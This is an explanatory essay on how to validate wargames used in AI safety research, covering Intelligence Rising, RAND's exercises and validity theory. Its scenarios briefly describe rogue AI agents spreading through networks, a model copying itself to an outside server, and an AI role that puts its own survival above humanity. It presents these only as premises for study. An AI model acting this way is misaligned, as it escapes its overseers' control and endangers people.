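# How to validate wargames used in AI safety research

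## What are AI safety wargames, and what are they used for?

A wargame is an exercise in which people take assigned roles and make decisions in a scenario that develops as they play. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) traces the form to late eighteenth-century Prussia, where it was a safe way to teach military strategy. Later designers adapted it to diplomacy, nuclear escalation, cyber operations and business. Since about 2018, researchers worried about advanced AI have built games in which players act as presidents, defence ministers, heads of AI companies and sometimes the AI itself. Many of these are tabletop exercises, which are discussion-based games that often follow a script of events the players' choices do not alter. Most of this field uses "wargame" broadly enough to include them.

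Avin and colleagues justify using games to study AI by citing Edward Parson's three conditions under which role-play suits a problem: the outcome depends on the interacting decisions of several actors, nobody has a good list of the options, and large organisations may have to work together. The arrival of very capable AI plausibly meets all three, and there is no earlier case to study.

The scenarios often use three terms: frontier AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and loss of control. Frontier AI means the most capable current models, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also includes the agents and robots built on them. An agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human help. AGI has no agreed definition. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, mention one definition in which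 an AI can do every intellectual task a human can, at least as well, and another based on how quickly it could become superhuman. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, use a less demanding definition, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI and unintended, potentially catastrophic consequences follow. This would seem to include an episode that engineers end within days.

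Differences in definition can affect what players recommend. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of a game about a race to AGI. They note that players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on what each player took AGI to be, so players in the same game were in effect responding to different crises.

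Nearly all the games have the same parts. The scenario sets the starting situation, such as the date, who has which technology and what has just happened. Roles define whom the players represent and what those people want and can do. Play proceeds in turns, each representing a stretch of game time. Deciding what the players' actions lead to is called adjudication, and it can rely on written rules, dice, a facilitator's judgement or some mixture. The game ends with a debrief. In Avin and colleagues' game, the facilitator uses it to reveal what the players could not see, and the players record what surprised them and where they think the facilitator ruled wrongly. Afterwards the organisers may write an after-action report, which is all that most outsiders ever see of the game.

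### Three formats

Shahar Avin, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and his colleagues have been developing the game Intelligence Rising since 2018. At first it had hardly any rules. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, players could take the role of any powerful actor and try any action, and an expert facilitator narrated the results. The designers later wrote down the actors, their resources, the research options and the method for resolving actions, which made runs more consistent and the facilitator's job easier.

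The codified game typically has four teams, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). In the version that Avin and colleagues published in 2020, the teams were the US government, the Chinese government, Alphabet and Tencent. Each government team had two players, a president and a defence chief, and each company team had a chief executive and a head of the AI lab. A turn begins with the facilitator's update on the state of the world. The teams negotiate with one another, and then each chooses its actions, some public and some secret. All four act within the same turn, so no team can wait to see a rival's secret actions before choosing its own.

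Research has the firmest rules. Each organisation has a limited stock of AI "talent", which it divides between research and development. Research moves the organisation along a technology tree, in which earlier technologies unlock later ones. It is hard to know how well such a tree matches real technical progress. Development turns unlocked technologies into products and capabilities. The players roll one die for each unit of talent on a project. If a project needed at least one six (a threshold invented here for illustration), a company that assigned one unit would succeed one time in six, and a company that assigned three would succeed about 42 per cent of the time. Players' actions can also move talent from one place to another, so policy feeds back into research.

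The rules for policy are much looser. In the free-form games, governments regulated, taxed or broke up technology companies, companies lobbied and bought one another's intellectual property, and both sides spied. The facilitator decided what followed, sometimes using a random number. Players were told to be realistic but not timid; as a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something they would give a 10 per cent chance of happening. The codified game adds a counter called "world chaos", which accumulates side effects such as global instability. Results go either to the team concerned or into the next world update, and then a new turn starts. Free-form games usually lasted four to eight turns, each covering a year or two.

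RAND, a large American policy research organisation, runs shorter exercises called "Day After AGI". They last two hours, need no preparation and take 10 to 16 people through two turns. In the standard set-up, which Smith and colleagues describe in detail, the players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Players speak for the interests of their office but need not imitate anyone who has held it. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

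In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, one of RAND's scenarios, a cyberattack through vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure controls has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. An expert briefs the players and takes their questions, then the facilitator leads them through objectives, options and likely consequences while a notetaker records the discussion. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through digital systems worldwide. They discuss what to do now and review their earlier recommendations. The game uses no dice and needs very little adjudication. In some runs of the series, RAND also asks what anyone could have done to prevent the crisis.

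The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a longer role-play based on AI 2027, its scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until superhuman AI exists by the end of 2027. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing it for an afternoon with about a dozen people. One played the US president, another his chief of staff, and a third the whole AI safety community. Adler played the AI. Each half-hour round represented a few months, and the AI grew more capable on the original forecast's timetable. The AI's values were set by rolling dice, and Adler's AI was not malicious but would put its own survival above the good of humanity. He admits that a real superintelligence would probably come up with better plans than his.

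These formats differ in what they leave open. In Intelligence Rising, nearly everything after the first turn depends on play, including which technologies arrive and who gets them, within the limits of the tree. In the AI 2027 exercise, the politics depend on play and the AI's values are random, but the pace of AI progress is assumed. In RAND's exercises, players reason freely about events that are fixed in advance. In Robot Insurgency, for example, one group might recommend shutting down vulnerable networks and another might prepare to confront China, but both would face the same spreading agents a week later.

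When the second turn is fixed, every group responds to the same news, so an analyst can compare their notes and see where the groups agreed. Avin and colleagues found it hard to identify patterns in their free-form games because the games covered so many different futures, and this was one attraction of adding structure. But a fixed turn cannot show whether a decision worked. If the agents spread whatever the players do, their spreading is not evidence that the shutdown was ineffective. In an open game the players do see consequences, but these come from the designers' rules and the facilitator's judgement, so an analyst has to decide how far to trust those.

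### How much use they get

In the autumn of 2025, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs over the previous year, across nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours each, that averages thirteen or fourteen players per run. RAND now refers to "hundreds of immersive simulations" on the web page for its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI.

The totals make the evidence on any one scenario look stronger than it is. Predd and colleagues reported on six runs, and Smith and colleagues on four. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) drew on ten exercises about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* drew on seven games, played between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China exploits American anger over AI and then attacks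 AI infrastructure.

The players also vary considerably. In one of the four Robot Insurgency runs, all eleven players were current or former government officials, while in another, nine of the twelve were junior analysts. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes games that used the RAND method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members in each country. Intelligence Rising has been run over a longer period but less often. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 of its games over four years.

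### Five purposes

People run these games for at least five reasons, and each has an organiser who openly claims it.

- To anticipate technology, organisers play through how AI capabilities and their effects might unfold. Avin and colleagues list the exploration of possible AI futures as one of the two primary purposes of their game.
- To study behaviour under pressure, researchers watch how people reason and choose in a crisis. Girven describes RAND's runs as a growing body of evidence on how people think, and sometimes falter, when technology outruns their understanding.
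- To test governance frameworks, players put a plan, rule or institution through a simulated crisis and see where it gives way. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page offers the exercises as tools to "test strategies", and Girven wants the platform to become a testbed for governance.
- To train decision-makers, organisers give them practice at a crisis they have not met. Shamir and colleagues designed their European exercises to help senior officials engage practically with AI risks.
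- To find failure modes, meaning specific ways in which a plan, an institution or an AI system can go wrong, designers look for what breaks or turns out to be missing. From the Societal Warfare games RAND reported critical gaps in coordination between federal and state governments.

Most organisers claim more than one of these. Training is the other primary purpose of Avin and colleagues' game. RAND says the exercises will anticipate risks, test strategies, inform policy and sharpen crisis decision-making. Girven says the goal is "not prediction but preparedness", but he also says the same runs prepare officials, produce evidence about human judgement and expose blind spots. It is reasonable to want several things from one exercise, but a researcher can learn very little from an exercise that trains its players well, and the reverse is also possible.

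An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, instead divides wargames into teaching, exploration and analysis. *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis*, a 2020 dissertation by RAND gaming researcher Elizabeth Bartels, divides policy games more finely, into four archetypes. A system exploration game is used to collect experts' beliefs about how the parts of a problem are connected. An alternative conditions game is used to compare players' decisions when some feature of the situation changes. An innovation game is used to find new options, and an evaluation game is used to judge existing ones against a standard.

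Two of the five purposes fit Bartels's categories well. Studying behaviour under pressure calls for an alternative conditions game, and testing a governance framework is evaluation. Finding failure modes usually begins as system exploration and moves towards innovation once players start proposing remedies. Anticipating technology is closest to system exploration, but that kind of game produces a map of what experts think matters, not a forecast. Training falls outside the scheme because Bartels was classifying games that produce analysis, and training is meant to change the players.

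The archetypes help in checking whether a wargame's design can support the claims made from it. RAND's exercises look mostly like system exploration with some innovation, since their stated outputs are the issues that players found critical and the capabilities and plans they wished they had. Girven also writes that RAND is learning how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. That is a claim about alternative conditions, and it needs runs that differ in speed and little else. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario and its options between runs to sharpen the discussion, which is sensible for that purpose but makes the runs harder to compare. Once they have enough runs of a scenario, they also plan to judge which policies would be best for the US government and others, which would be evaluation. Because the second turn doesn't change with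 the players' choices, more runs can show which policies people favour and how consistently, but evidence of how those policies would fare has to come from elsewhere.

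## What does it mean for a wargame to be valid?

The US military has formal rules for deciding when to trust a model or simulation, most recently in the Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024). According to AcqNotes' *Verification Validation and Accreditation*, validation means determining how accurately a model and its data represent the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model". A model of a port might be accurate enough to work out how many ships can unload in a week but useless for planning the port's missile defence. The department separately certifies models as acceptable for specific purposes, a step called accreditation.

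We can't judge whether a model is valid until someone has stated its purpose. The same is true of wargames, but they are more complicated because people are part of how they work and they usually produce a written conclusion rather than a number. The most useful account of validity for wargames comes from educational testing. Michael Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) argues that we validate a proposed interpretation or use of test scores, never the test itself, and that more ambitious claims need more support.

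Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, apply Kane's account to the simulations that medical schools use to assess doctors, and illustrate it with a blood test. The prostate-specific antigen test is highly reliable, and its results are strongly associated with prostate cancer. But doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because results are often high in healthy men, which leads to needless biopsies, and because treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help. It is still useful for monitoring patients after treatment. Cook and Hatala also point out that calling an assessment "validated" means only that somebody has collected evidence about it, and that evidence could be unfavourable or concern some other use. Calling a wargame "validated" would be equally uninformative.

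In a hypothetical example, a research group runs a game ten times, with new players each time. In every run, the team playing an AI company learns that its newest model has copied itself to an outside server and that engineers needed two days to remove the copy. No rule requires the company to tell the government team. The organisers record that the company hid the incident in seven runs, and their after-action report recommends a law making reporting compulsory.

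Kane divides the argument from those ten runs to that law into four inferences. The first, scoring, goes from what the players did to the record of it, and depends on whether the seven teams really concealed anything. The second, generalisation, goes from these ten runs to all the similar runs that could have been held, and depends on whether other players would do the same. The third, extrapolation, goes from games to the world, and depends on whether real companies would do the same. The fourth, decision, goes from a belief about companies to an action, and here the question is whether reporting should be compulsory. The four inferences and the evidence for each make up a validity argument. Cook and Hatala advise researchers to write out the inferences before they collect any evidence, and to test the most doubtful assumptions first.

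### Kinds of validity, and some things that are not validity

Wargamers also use an older vocabulary that distinguishes several kinds of validity. Face validity means that a game looks right to the people who play or sponsor it. If a former technology executive said after one of the ten runs that it felt just like her old job, that would be face validity. But she might be responding to the jargon and office politics, which have little to do with whether real companies report incidents. Cook and Hatala would drop the term. They compare relying on appearances to judging a car's speed by its colour.

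Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture, in this case a company's willingness to hide a safety problem. Researchers rely on it when they have no definitive measure to compare with, and test it by looking for patterns that ought to appear. For instance, teams should hide more incidents when disclosure would do them more harm. If the amount of harm made no difference, the organisers might suspect that players hadn't understood how to report.

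Internal validity is the extent to which we can attribute a difference between runs to the factor the organisers varied. The ten runs all had the same setup, so they can't show why the companies hid the incident. To find out whether the companies hid it because they feared losing a government contract, the organisers would need to put a contract at stake in some runs but not others, and keep everything else the same.

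External validity is how far a result holds for real actors and settings. In *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) use the closely related term "ecological validity" for how well behaviour under test conditions reflects real-world behaviour, and they consider it a particular strength of wargames.

Predictive validity is how well a game's results match what happens afterwards. It would be the most convincing kind of validity, but the evidence comes too late for anyone who must decide now, and the decision can make the prediction impossible to test. If the reporting law passed, for example, nobody would find out how many incidents companies would have hidden without it. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, written when he chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, argues that no wargame can truly predict,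 because chance affects too much of what happens in war. He considers valid knowledge from a game predictive only in the limited sense that it points to causes and effects that help someone choose better than they would in ignorance.

Reliability is different from all of these. A reliable game gives the same result when the players, facilitators or coders change, but that result can still be wrong. For example, if the briefing describes the government as hostile to AI companies, group after group may keep quiet because of the briefing.

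Realism is also different from validity. Rubel notes that many generals have praised chess and Go as preparation for battle, though both games leave out nearly everything about war except conflict. He thinks a game should be as realistic as possible until extra detail begins to hide what the game is meant to examine. An accurate model of the company's finances would make the ten runs more realistic, but it would help answer the question about reporting only if money influenced the choice.

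Players' enjoyment or distress is even weaker evidence of validity. In June 2001, Johns Hopkins University's biodefence centre and a Washington think tank ran Dark Winter, a game about a smallpox outbreak in which former senator Sam Nunn played the president. Nunn later told Congress about the shock and horror of the simulated weeks. The designers had assumed that each case would infect ten other people. In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) consider this rate a mistake that made the epidemic nearly unstoppable and distorted what the players learned. They strongly favour gripping games, but they use Dark Winter as a warning that a game can grip its players with a false premise.

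### The four links in the example

The seven runs are harder to score than they seem. Suppose that in four of them the company team decided to tell nobody. In another, the team told the president's chief of staff in private. In the sixth, the team meant to report in the next turn, but the game ended. In the seventh, the team never noticed that it could report. A coder could reasonably count anywhere from four to seven concealments.

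The organisers could defend their count with a definition of concealment written before the first run, recordings of the discussions, and a debrief question about what each team had intended. They would also want two coders to work separately, without knowing which result the sponsor hopes for. *Learning to diagnose collaboratively*, which validates a simulation for medical students, treats agreement between raters as evidence for the scoring inference. But agreement doesn't show that the definition is good, because two coders could agree while both counting forgetfulness as concealment.

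The facilitator's part in each run needs checking too. Rubel imagines two naval games in which several ships of the same type sink. The designers of one game were testing how well the ship could defend itself. In the other, the umpires sank the ships to see how commanders would handle the reports. An analyst who added up the losses from both games would find a weakness in the ship that only one of them had tested. Likewise, if a facilitator nudged a company team towards silence because the next turn depended on a secret, that run isn't evidence that companies keep secrets.

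It is hard to generalise from ten runs because they are consistent with a wide range of underlying rates. More runs would narrow that range but would not correct a lopsided choice of players. Rubel describes a military organisation that combined findings from many wargames and gave more weight to those that came up more often. The same senior people kept being invited and making the same comments, so their opinions gained weight with every game. The organisers of the concealment game would do better to recruit players from several professions, use more than one facilitator and vary the details of the incident. A rate that stayed similar across these changes would probably hold for other groups too.

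Extrapolation is harder, because more runs can't settle it. Rubel finds that players tend to be more aggressive than real commanders. In a game, no lives are at stake, no subordinates protest, and nobody has to plan for what happens after the last turn. A team playing a company likewise has no engineers threatening to go to the press and no regulator to face next year, so real companies might hide less than the players did. But the players also don't own shares that would collapse if the news got out, so real companies might hide more. The evidence has to come mainly from outside the game, for example from how firms in aviation or cyber security have handled incidents that only they knew about, and from interviews with the people who handle incidents at AI companies. Having those people play the company would also help a little.

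Even if all of this went well and real companies would hide seven incidents in ten, a reporting law could still be a mistake. Companies might stop looking for incidents they would have to report, or the regulator might be unable to act on the reports it received. Reporting was voluntary in all ten runs, so they provide no evidence about compulsory reporting. Runs under a compulsory rule would provide some, and experience with existing reporting laws would provide more. The decision also depends on how much cost and intrusion people will accept for safety, which no game can determine.

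Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that this last inference shouldn't share a name with the others, because the support for what a score means and the support for using it are "two incompatible concerns" that theorists have forced under one word. The example partly supports him, since a researcher could establish that companies hide incidents without having an opinion on legislation. But anyone who recommends a law based on the ten runs has to defend both steps, whatever they call them.

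The Center for Assessment's *Advancing Contemporary Validity Theory and Practice* warns that a fully specified argument in Kane's style can become so complex that people give up on validity studies altogether. For most wargames, one page with the four questions on it would be a large improvement. In the concealment example, the organisers would see within minutes that nothing supports the decision link, and could address that before spending weeks on coding.

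### What a broken link does to each purpose

Organisers with different purposes would draw different conclusions from the same ten runs of a wargame, so a flaw that invalidates one conclusion may not affect another.

| Purpose | Conclusion from the ten runs | Breaks that sink it | Breaks it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipating technology | Public knowledge of AI failures will lag well behind the facts | Scoring, generalisation, extrapolation | Decision |
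| Studying behaviour under pressure | Company leaders tend to hide safety incidents | Scoring, generalisation, extrapolation | Decision |
| Testing a governance framework | Compulsory reporting should replace voluntary reporting | Any of the four | None |
| Training decision-makers | Officials who played will deal better with a secretive company | Extrapolation | Scoring, generalisation, decision |
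| Finding failure modes | If the company stays silent, the government has no way to learn of an incident | Extrapolation | Scoring, generalisation, decision |

If the results of a study of behaviour don't extrapolate to the real world, they still show how people act in games of this type. That finding might justify further research, but it would not justify passing a law.

A miscount doesn't undermine the game's use for training, because training doesn't use the count. But the crisis must resemble one that officials will face. If real companies report promptly, the players have practised for the wrong problem, much as Dark Winter's players practised for the wrong disease. Training also needs a separate argument linking what people did in the game to what they later do at work, and the ten runs contain no evidence about that link.

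A wargame needs the least validity when it is used to search for failure modes. One run is enough to expose a gap, and the run in which the team overlooked its chance to report exposes the same gap as the others, because the government still didn't find out. The finding could be wrong if a real government had another source of information, such as inspectors inside the company, but someone can check that without playing the game. Rubel describes a real homeland security game in which a state's emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally in a disaster and couldn't just expect it to arrive. He calls this knowledge "not in the least conditional", and the agency needed only one game to acquire it.

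The same pattern appears in medical education. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* (2026) reports on a checklist for assessing how surgical staff set up a surgical robot. Independent raters agreed well enough, and the assessment took place on a working robot. The paper nevertheless concludes that the evidence supports using the checklist to guide trainees' learning but not yet to accredit them.

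### Craft or social science?

Wargamers disagree about how much of this checking is possible, or even desirable. In *国際政治学における分析手法としてのウォーゲームの活用*, a Japanese survey of wargaming as a research method in international politics, Kurita (栗田, 2025) connects this dispute to an older one, described by Elizabeth Bartels, over whether games are a science or an art.

Rubel's case for craft starts from the kind of problem wargames are for, in which people don't yet know all the important elements. A loosely structured tool applied to such a problem gives knowledge he calls "indicative", which points to possibilities and to potential causes and effects that somebody must then judge. He wants analysts to treat a run much as a historian treats a battle, by establishing what happened, tracing it back to the players' decisions and the umpires' rulings, and evaluating the choices. He would be suspicious of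 a result like "seven in ten". Players do things in games that they would never do in reality, and umpires rarely note when this happens, so when he compares games he attaches no significance to how often something occurs. He prefers to collect a different lesson from each game and fit the lessons together.

Rubel separates games that follow fixed rules from games in which umpires decide what happens. The outcome of a fixed-rule game can be informative if the rules are good, whereas an umpired game can expose flaws in a plan but can't show who would win. On that view, Intelligence Rising's dice-driven research results could in principle be better evidence than its facilitator's rulings on policy, provided that the technology tree is sound. Rubel also says that an event whose only data are the participants' remarks isn't really a wargame. By that standard, RAND's "Day After" exercises probably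 don't qualify, because they mostly produce a record of discussion.

Perla and McGrady, who worked at the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that serves the US Navy, put more weight on what the players experience. Someone who reads a report about a crisis can set it aside, but a player must act on the information and live with the result in front of other people. They argue that this gives players a "synthetic experience" closer to real life than a novel or a film, and that it prepares them even for crises that differ from the one they played. They admit that such games are hard to record properly and hard to repeat, and that they can't be replicated the way a computer simulation can.

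Researchers on the other side want wargames to meet the standards of social science. Ivanka Barzashka made this demand in the title of a 2019 article, *Wargaming: How to Turn Vogue into Science*. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues want to use games to study events that are too rare to observe, and complain that scholars have had little guidance on how to do it. Andrew Reddie and Jacquelyn Schneider have each led experiments in which researchers run one simple game many times and change a single feature. They reason that one run shows only one way events could have gone. Without comparison and repetition, an analyst can't separate the effect of a policy from the effect of a forceful player.

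Wargamers of the craft school reply, as Kurita reports, that these simple games leave out too much of reality, that repeating them often means using players who have never made policy, and that such artificial games can't be expected to establish general causal laws. Their best point is that the games lose immersion. A rich scenario with consequences is supposed to make players decide as they would in life, but to keep comparisons clean, experimenters use imaginary countries and sometimes remove the live opponent, so that players never face the consequences of their choices. The experimenters concede that they have given up some immersion.

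The social scientists have a good answer to these objections. Kurita finds no research that establishes how much immersion players need or how much each feature of a game contributes to it, and Lin-Greenberg and colleagues ask whether immersion changes players' behaviour at all. Traditional designers rely on it nonetheless. They also simplify reality, with no systematic rule for what to leave out. Researchers should also test whether experts play differently from laypeople before dismissing the experiments on that ground. If a game's quality depends on its designer's judgement, outsiders have no way to assess it.

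Rubel largely agrees with this last complaint. He warns that amateurs and con artists can put on large, expensive games that appear successful but are worthless, and he wants a professional society with common standards and a refereed journal. He also makes exceptions to his objection to counting. He allows it for games designed to be analysed together, and he accepts statistics from repeated simple games about command and control, because the players actually pass orders and reports to one another. Perla and McGrady mention that their colleague Stephen Downes-Martin has pressed them to make wargaming more of a science, but they leave the matter open.

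In the concealment example, the two camps would mostly work on different links. An experiment that runs the game with and without a penalty for disclosure could show whether the penalty makes players stay silent. A long, absorbing game with former AI executives might give better grounds for thinking that real companies would behave the same way, though the craft school would have to show that it does. Organisers who want to recommend a law would need both kinds of evidence, as well as evidence about laws.

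A more radical position is that nobody can validate a wargame. *Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where “Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better”?* (2024), a preprint, comes close to it. It argues that the insights from a game should be judged by whether players' decisions faithfully reflect their mental models. That may be impossible to measure, and two players can reach the same decision from quite different models. It rejects judging the insights by whether decisions succeed, because a sensible decision can fail on a roll of the dice, or by whether players are consistent, because different people bring different knowledge to the same situation. For games about advanced AI, one could add that there are no past cases to compare with.

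This is a good argument against certifying a game as valid, and it shows how hard it is to infer players' reasoning from their choices. But it doesn't apply to every conclusion someone might draw. Coders can check whether a company team told the government, another research group can run the same scenario with other people, and other industries have records of what firms did with bad news. None of that would prove that AI companies hide incidents, but Cook and Hatala say that no test can prove a claim of validity. As with a scientific hypothesis, evidence can only support the claim or count against it. A sceptic who thinks no evidence could bear on the conclusion should also oppose using the ten games to argue for the law.

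## How much can be concluded from a handful of games run by their own designers?

Intelligence Rising has a real record, unlike the ten hypothetical concealment runs. Between September 2020 and July 2024, three facilitators ran 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours of play, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues published the lessons they drew. One lesson was that AI companies advance faster than governments can plan for. All three facilitators helped create the game and are among the paper's four authors. They state this openly and give enough detail for readers to ask how much of each lesson came from the players and how much from the facilitators.

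### What the designers wrote in

The designers built Intelligence Rising so that companies race ahead and create problems for governments, unless the governments regulate early or invest in foresight. The facilitators then noticed that companies outpaced governments in most games. That result came partly from the rules and partly from the players, since the government teams could have acted early and mostly didn't. But the designers also decided how hard acting early would be. The first structured version limited each team to two policy actions a turn, to make attention scarce, so a government that used both on a trade dispute had none left for AI. Games played under that limit can't show whether governments with four actions would still fall behind.

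Another of the paper's lessons is that a few companies and states hold most of the power to steer AI. A game with four teams could hardly have shown power to be widely spread. Gruetzemacher and colleagues support this lesson mainly with facts about where research talent and computer chips are concentrated, and the games don't strengthen their case.

RAND's Robot Insurgency has the same difficulty. In the first turn, the designers didn't tell the players who had carried out the cyberattack, so it isn't surprising that the first takeaway Smith and colleagues list is that attribution emerged as a key need. The players' reasoning is more informative, because it doesn't follow automatically from leaving the attacker's name out of the briefing. They wanted to mobilise quickly around Taiwan if China was responsible, but to get China's help in locking down networks if a rogue AI was, and they thought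 the government couldn't do both. They also looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

Changing the script can help show whether a result came from the script or from the players. Smith and colleagues say that future runs may let players attribute the attack quickly. If those players still can't settle on a response, attribution was probably not the main obstacle in the earlier runs.

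Who designed a game also matters when it is used for training, because players come away with a feel for the world as the designers believed it to be. The designers' influence is less of a problem when the game is used to look for failure modes, though players will mostly find gaps related to the crisis they have been given.

### Rulings

Most decisions in Intelligence Rising are free-form policy actions, and the three facilitators differed a little in how they resolved them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the examples of nationalising a company and judging whether an advanced AI system is safe. A ruling on safety can nearly decide how the game ends. If one facilitator tends to rule that hurried systems are unsafe, races in that facilitator's games will often end in disaster, and the number of disasters will partly reflect the facilitator's opinions.

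Stephen Downes-Martin argues that the adjudicator is the dominant player in a wargame rather than an impartial controller, and that analysts should study adjudicators' behaviour as they study the players'. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) takes up this argument and uses AI models as adjudicators to measure part of the problem. Epstein took 378 player actions from nine games of an exercise about AI agents that broke into a company's servers. In the exercise, a player states an action's odds of success, the adjudicator turns them into a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die determines whether the action succeeds. Epstein kept the actions and die rolls fixed and had the models adjudicate the actions again.

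Running the same model a second time reversed 14 to 16 per cent of the outcomes when the model set the target from its own judgement, and 3 to 6 per cent when it started from a number in the rulebook and could adjust it. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only eight, because 24 changes turned failures into successes and 16 did the opposite. An organiser who compared only the adjudicators' overall success rates would have missed most of these changes. One of the exercise's four published findings depended on just 15 rulings, and every re-run changed how often that finding appeared.

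The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Epstein belongs to the Long Game Project, which produced the exercise. Human facilitators may also be more consistent than language models, or less so. It is probably still true of games run by people that a conclusion about a whole game can depend on a few judgement calls, and that readers rarely learn how many.

### Players who chose to come

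Most of Intelligence Rising's players came to it by word of mouth. Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and are often very worried about AI. The other 38 were for existing groups, including university courses, think tanks, student societies and four AI companies. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so.

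Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this expertise made the play more realistic, and it may have. It also means that many players had probably read the same arguments as the facilitators and arrived expecting a dangerous race. It's hard to guess which way this would bias the results. A player who worries about AI might run a simulated company more cautiously than a real executive would, or more recklessly because they imagine executives behave that way. Without players from outside these circles, an analyst can't correct for this bias.

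RAND recruits more deliberately. Its staff started with government offices that deal with AI policy, added agencies with national security duties, and then followed recommendations and invited policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. Still, 33 of the 50 players in the four Robot Insurgency runs were analysts from RAND and other organisations. The other 17 were current or former officials, and 11 of them played in the same run, so any claim about what officials would do depends largely on that run.

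### From play to findings

After each game of Intelligence Rising, the organisers encouraged the facilitator to fill in a form. On it, facilitators could describe the main events and rank the prominence of eleven themes, such as espionage, military threats and agreements between states. They completed forms for 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, they also wrote a report for the client.

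The 26 missing forms matter a great deal for any claim about how often something happened. If the forms showed a treaty collapsing in 12 of the 17 documented games (71 per cent), the true figure for all 43 games could be anywhere from 12 (28 per cent) to 38 (88 per cent), depending on what happened in the other 26. The facilitators' memories narrow that range, but people remember dramatic games better than dull ones. Themes outside the eleven were also less likely to be recorded.

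To turn all this into findings, Alexander Saeri, the one author who hadn't facilitated, led a structured elicitation, a procedure for collecting experts' judgements in fixed steps. The group agreed on three questions: what insights policymakers need to hear, what storylines recurred, and how the facilitators' own views had changed. Saeri gave each facilitator a refresher document made from their own forms, and each then listed their answers alone. In a final session, the three facilitators sorted all the answers into clusters on a virtual board and agreed on a label for each cluster.

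The facilitators wrote their lists separately, so the most confident of them couldn't set the agenda for the others. The refresher documents made them less dependent on whichever games they happened to recall, at least where forms existed. Having someone else lead the discussion probably helped too.

The three facilitators' reflections still weren't independent, as they acknowledge, because they had passed lessons to one another between games for years. Suppose one of them had remarked in 2021 that secret projects always leak. All three might then have watched for leaks and put them on their lists in 2024, and a reader would see three people agreeing on what began as one person's observation. The facilitators also did the clustering themselves, and the method they describe includes no outside check against records of play, no measure of agreement and no count of the games in which each theme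 appeared. Choosing insights because policymakers need to hear them is reasonable, but it selects for importance and gives little evidence of frequency.

RAND divides up the work more. A notetaker, not the facilitator, keeps the record, and analysts who watched the session later pick out from the notes the issues that determined the players' decisions, along with the capabilities and plans the players wanted. For the Robot Insurgency report, two RAND colleagues then reviewed the draft. Nobody had to reconstruct a game from several years earlier. Smith and colleagues also often report how many runs a point came up in. For example, players discussed the public's reaction in two of the four runs, and in one run they pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary communications.

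Selection still comes in at two stages. First, the notetakers recorded both needs that players stated and needs that the discussion only implied. If a group argues over who attacked Los Angeles, a notetaker has to decide whether this implies a need for a new government laboratory or just for a better briefing. The analysts then decide which issues were critical. Smith and colleagues don't report whether two analysts working separately from the same notes would have chosen the same issues. Peer reviewers can catch a conclusion that doesn't follow from the draft, but they would need the recordings or other people's notes to catch a bad note.

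Organisers also choose which runs to write up. Outsiders can't tell how closely the runs in RAND's reports resemble the hundreds of others.

### What the numbers can bear

If each run "adds data", as Girven puts it, an analyst can work out roughly how much.

In all four Robot Insurgency runs, players said that dealing with a rogue AI would require international cooperation, including with China. Even if only half of all the groups that might have played would say this, four groups in a row would say it one time in sixteen. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for four out of four is from about 40 per cent to 100 per cent. If the true rate were 40 per cent, all four groups would say it only about 2.6 per cent of the time. For the seven concealments in ten hypothetical runs, the interval is from about 35 to 93 per cent. Either set of runs would be consistent with something most groups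 do or something only a minority do.

These intervals also assume that the runs were independent and of the same game. That is doubtful, because RAND made small changes between runs, which Smith and colleagues don't list. For example, if players in an early run had asked about working with China, and the organisers had then added that to the options, the next group's interest in it would not be independent evidence.

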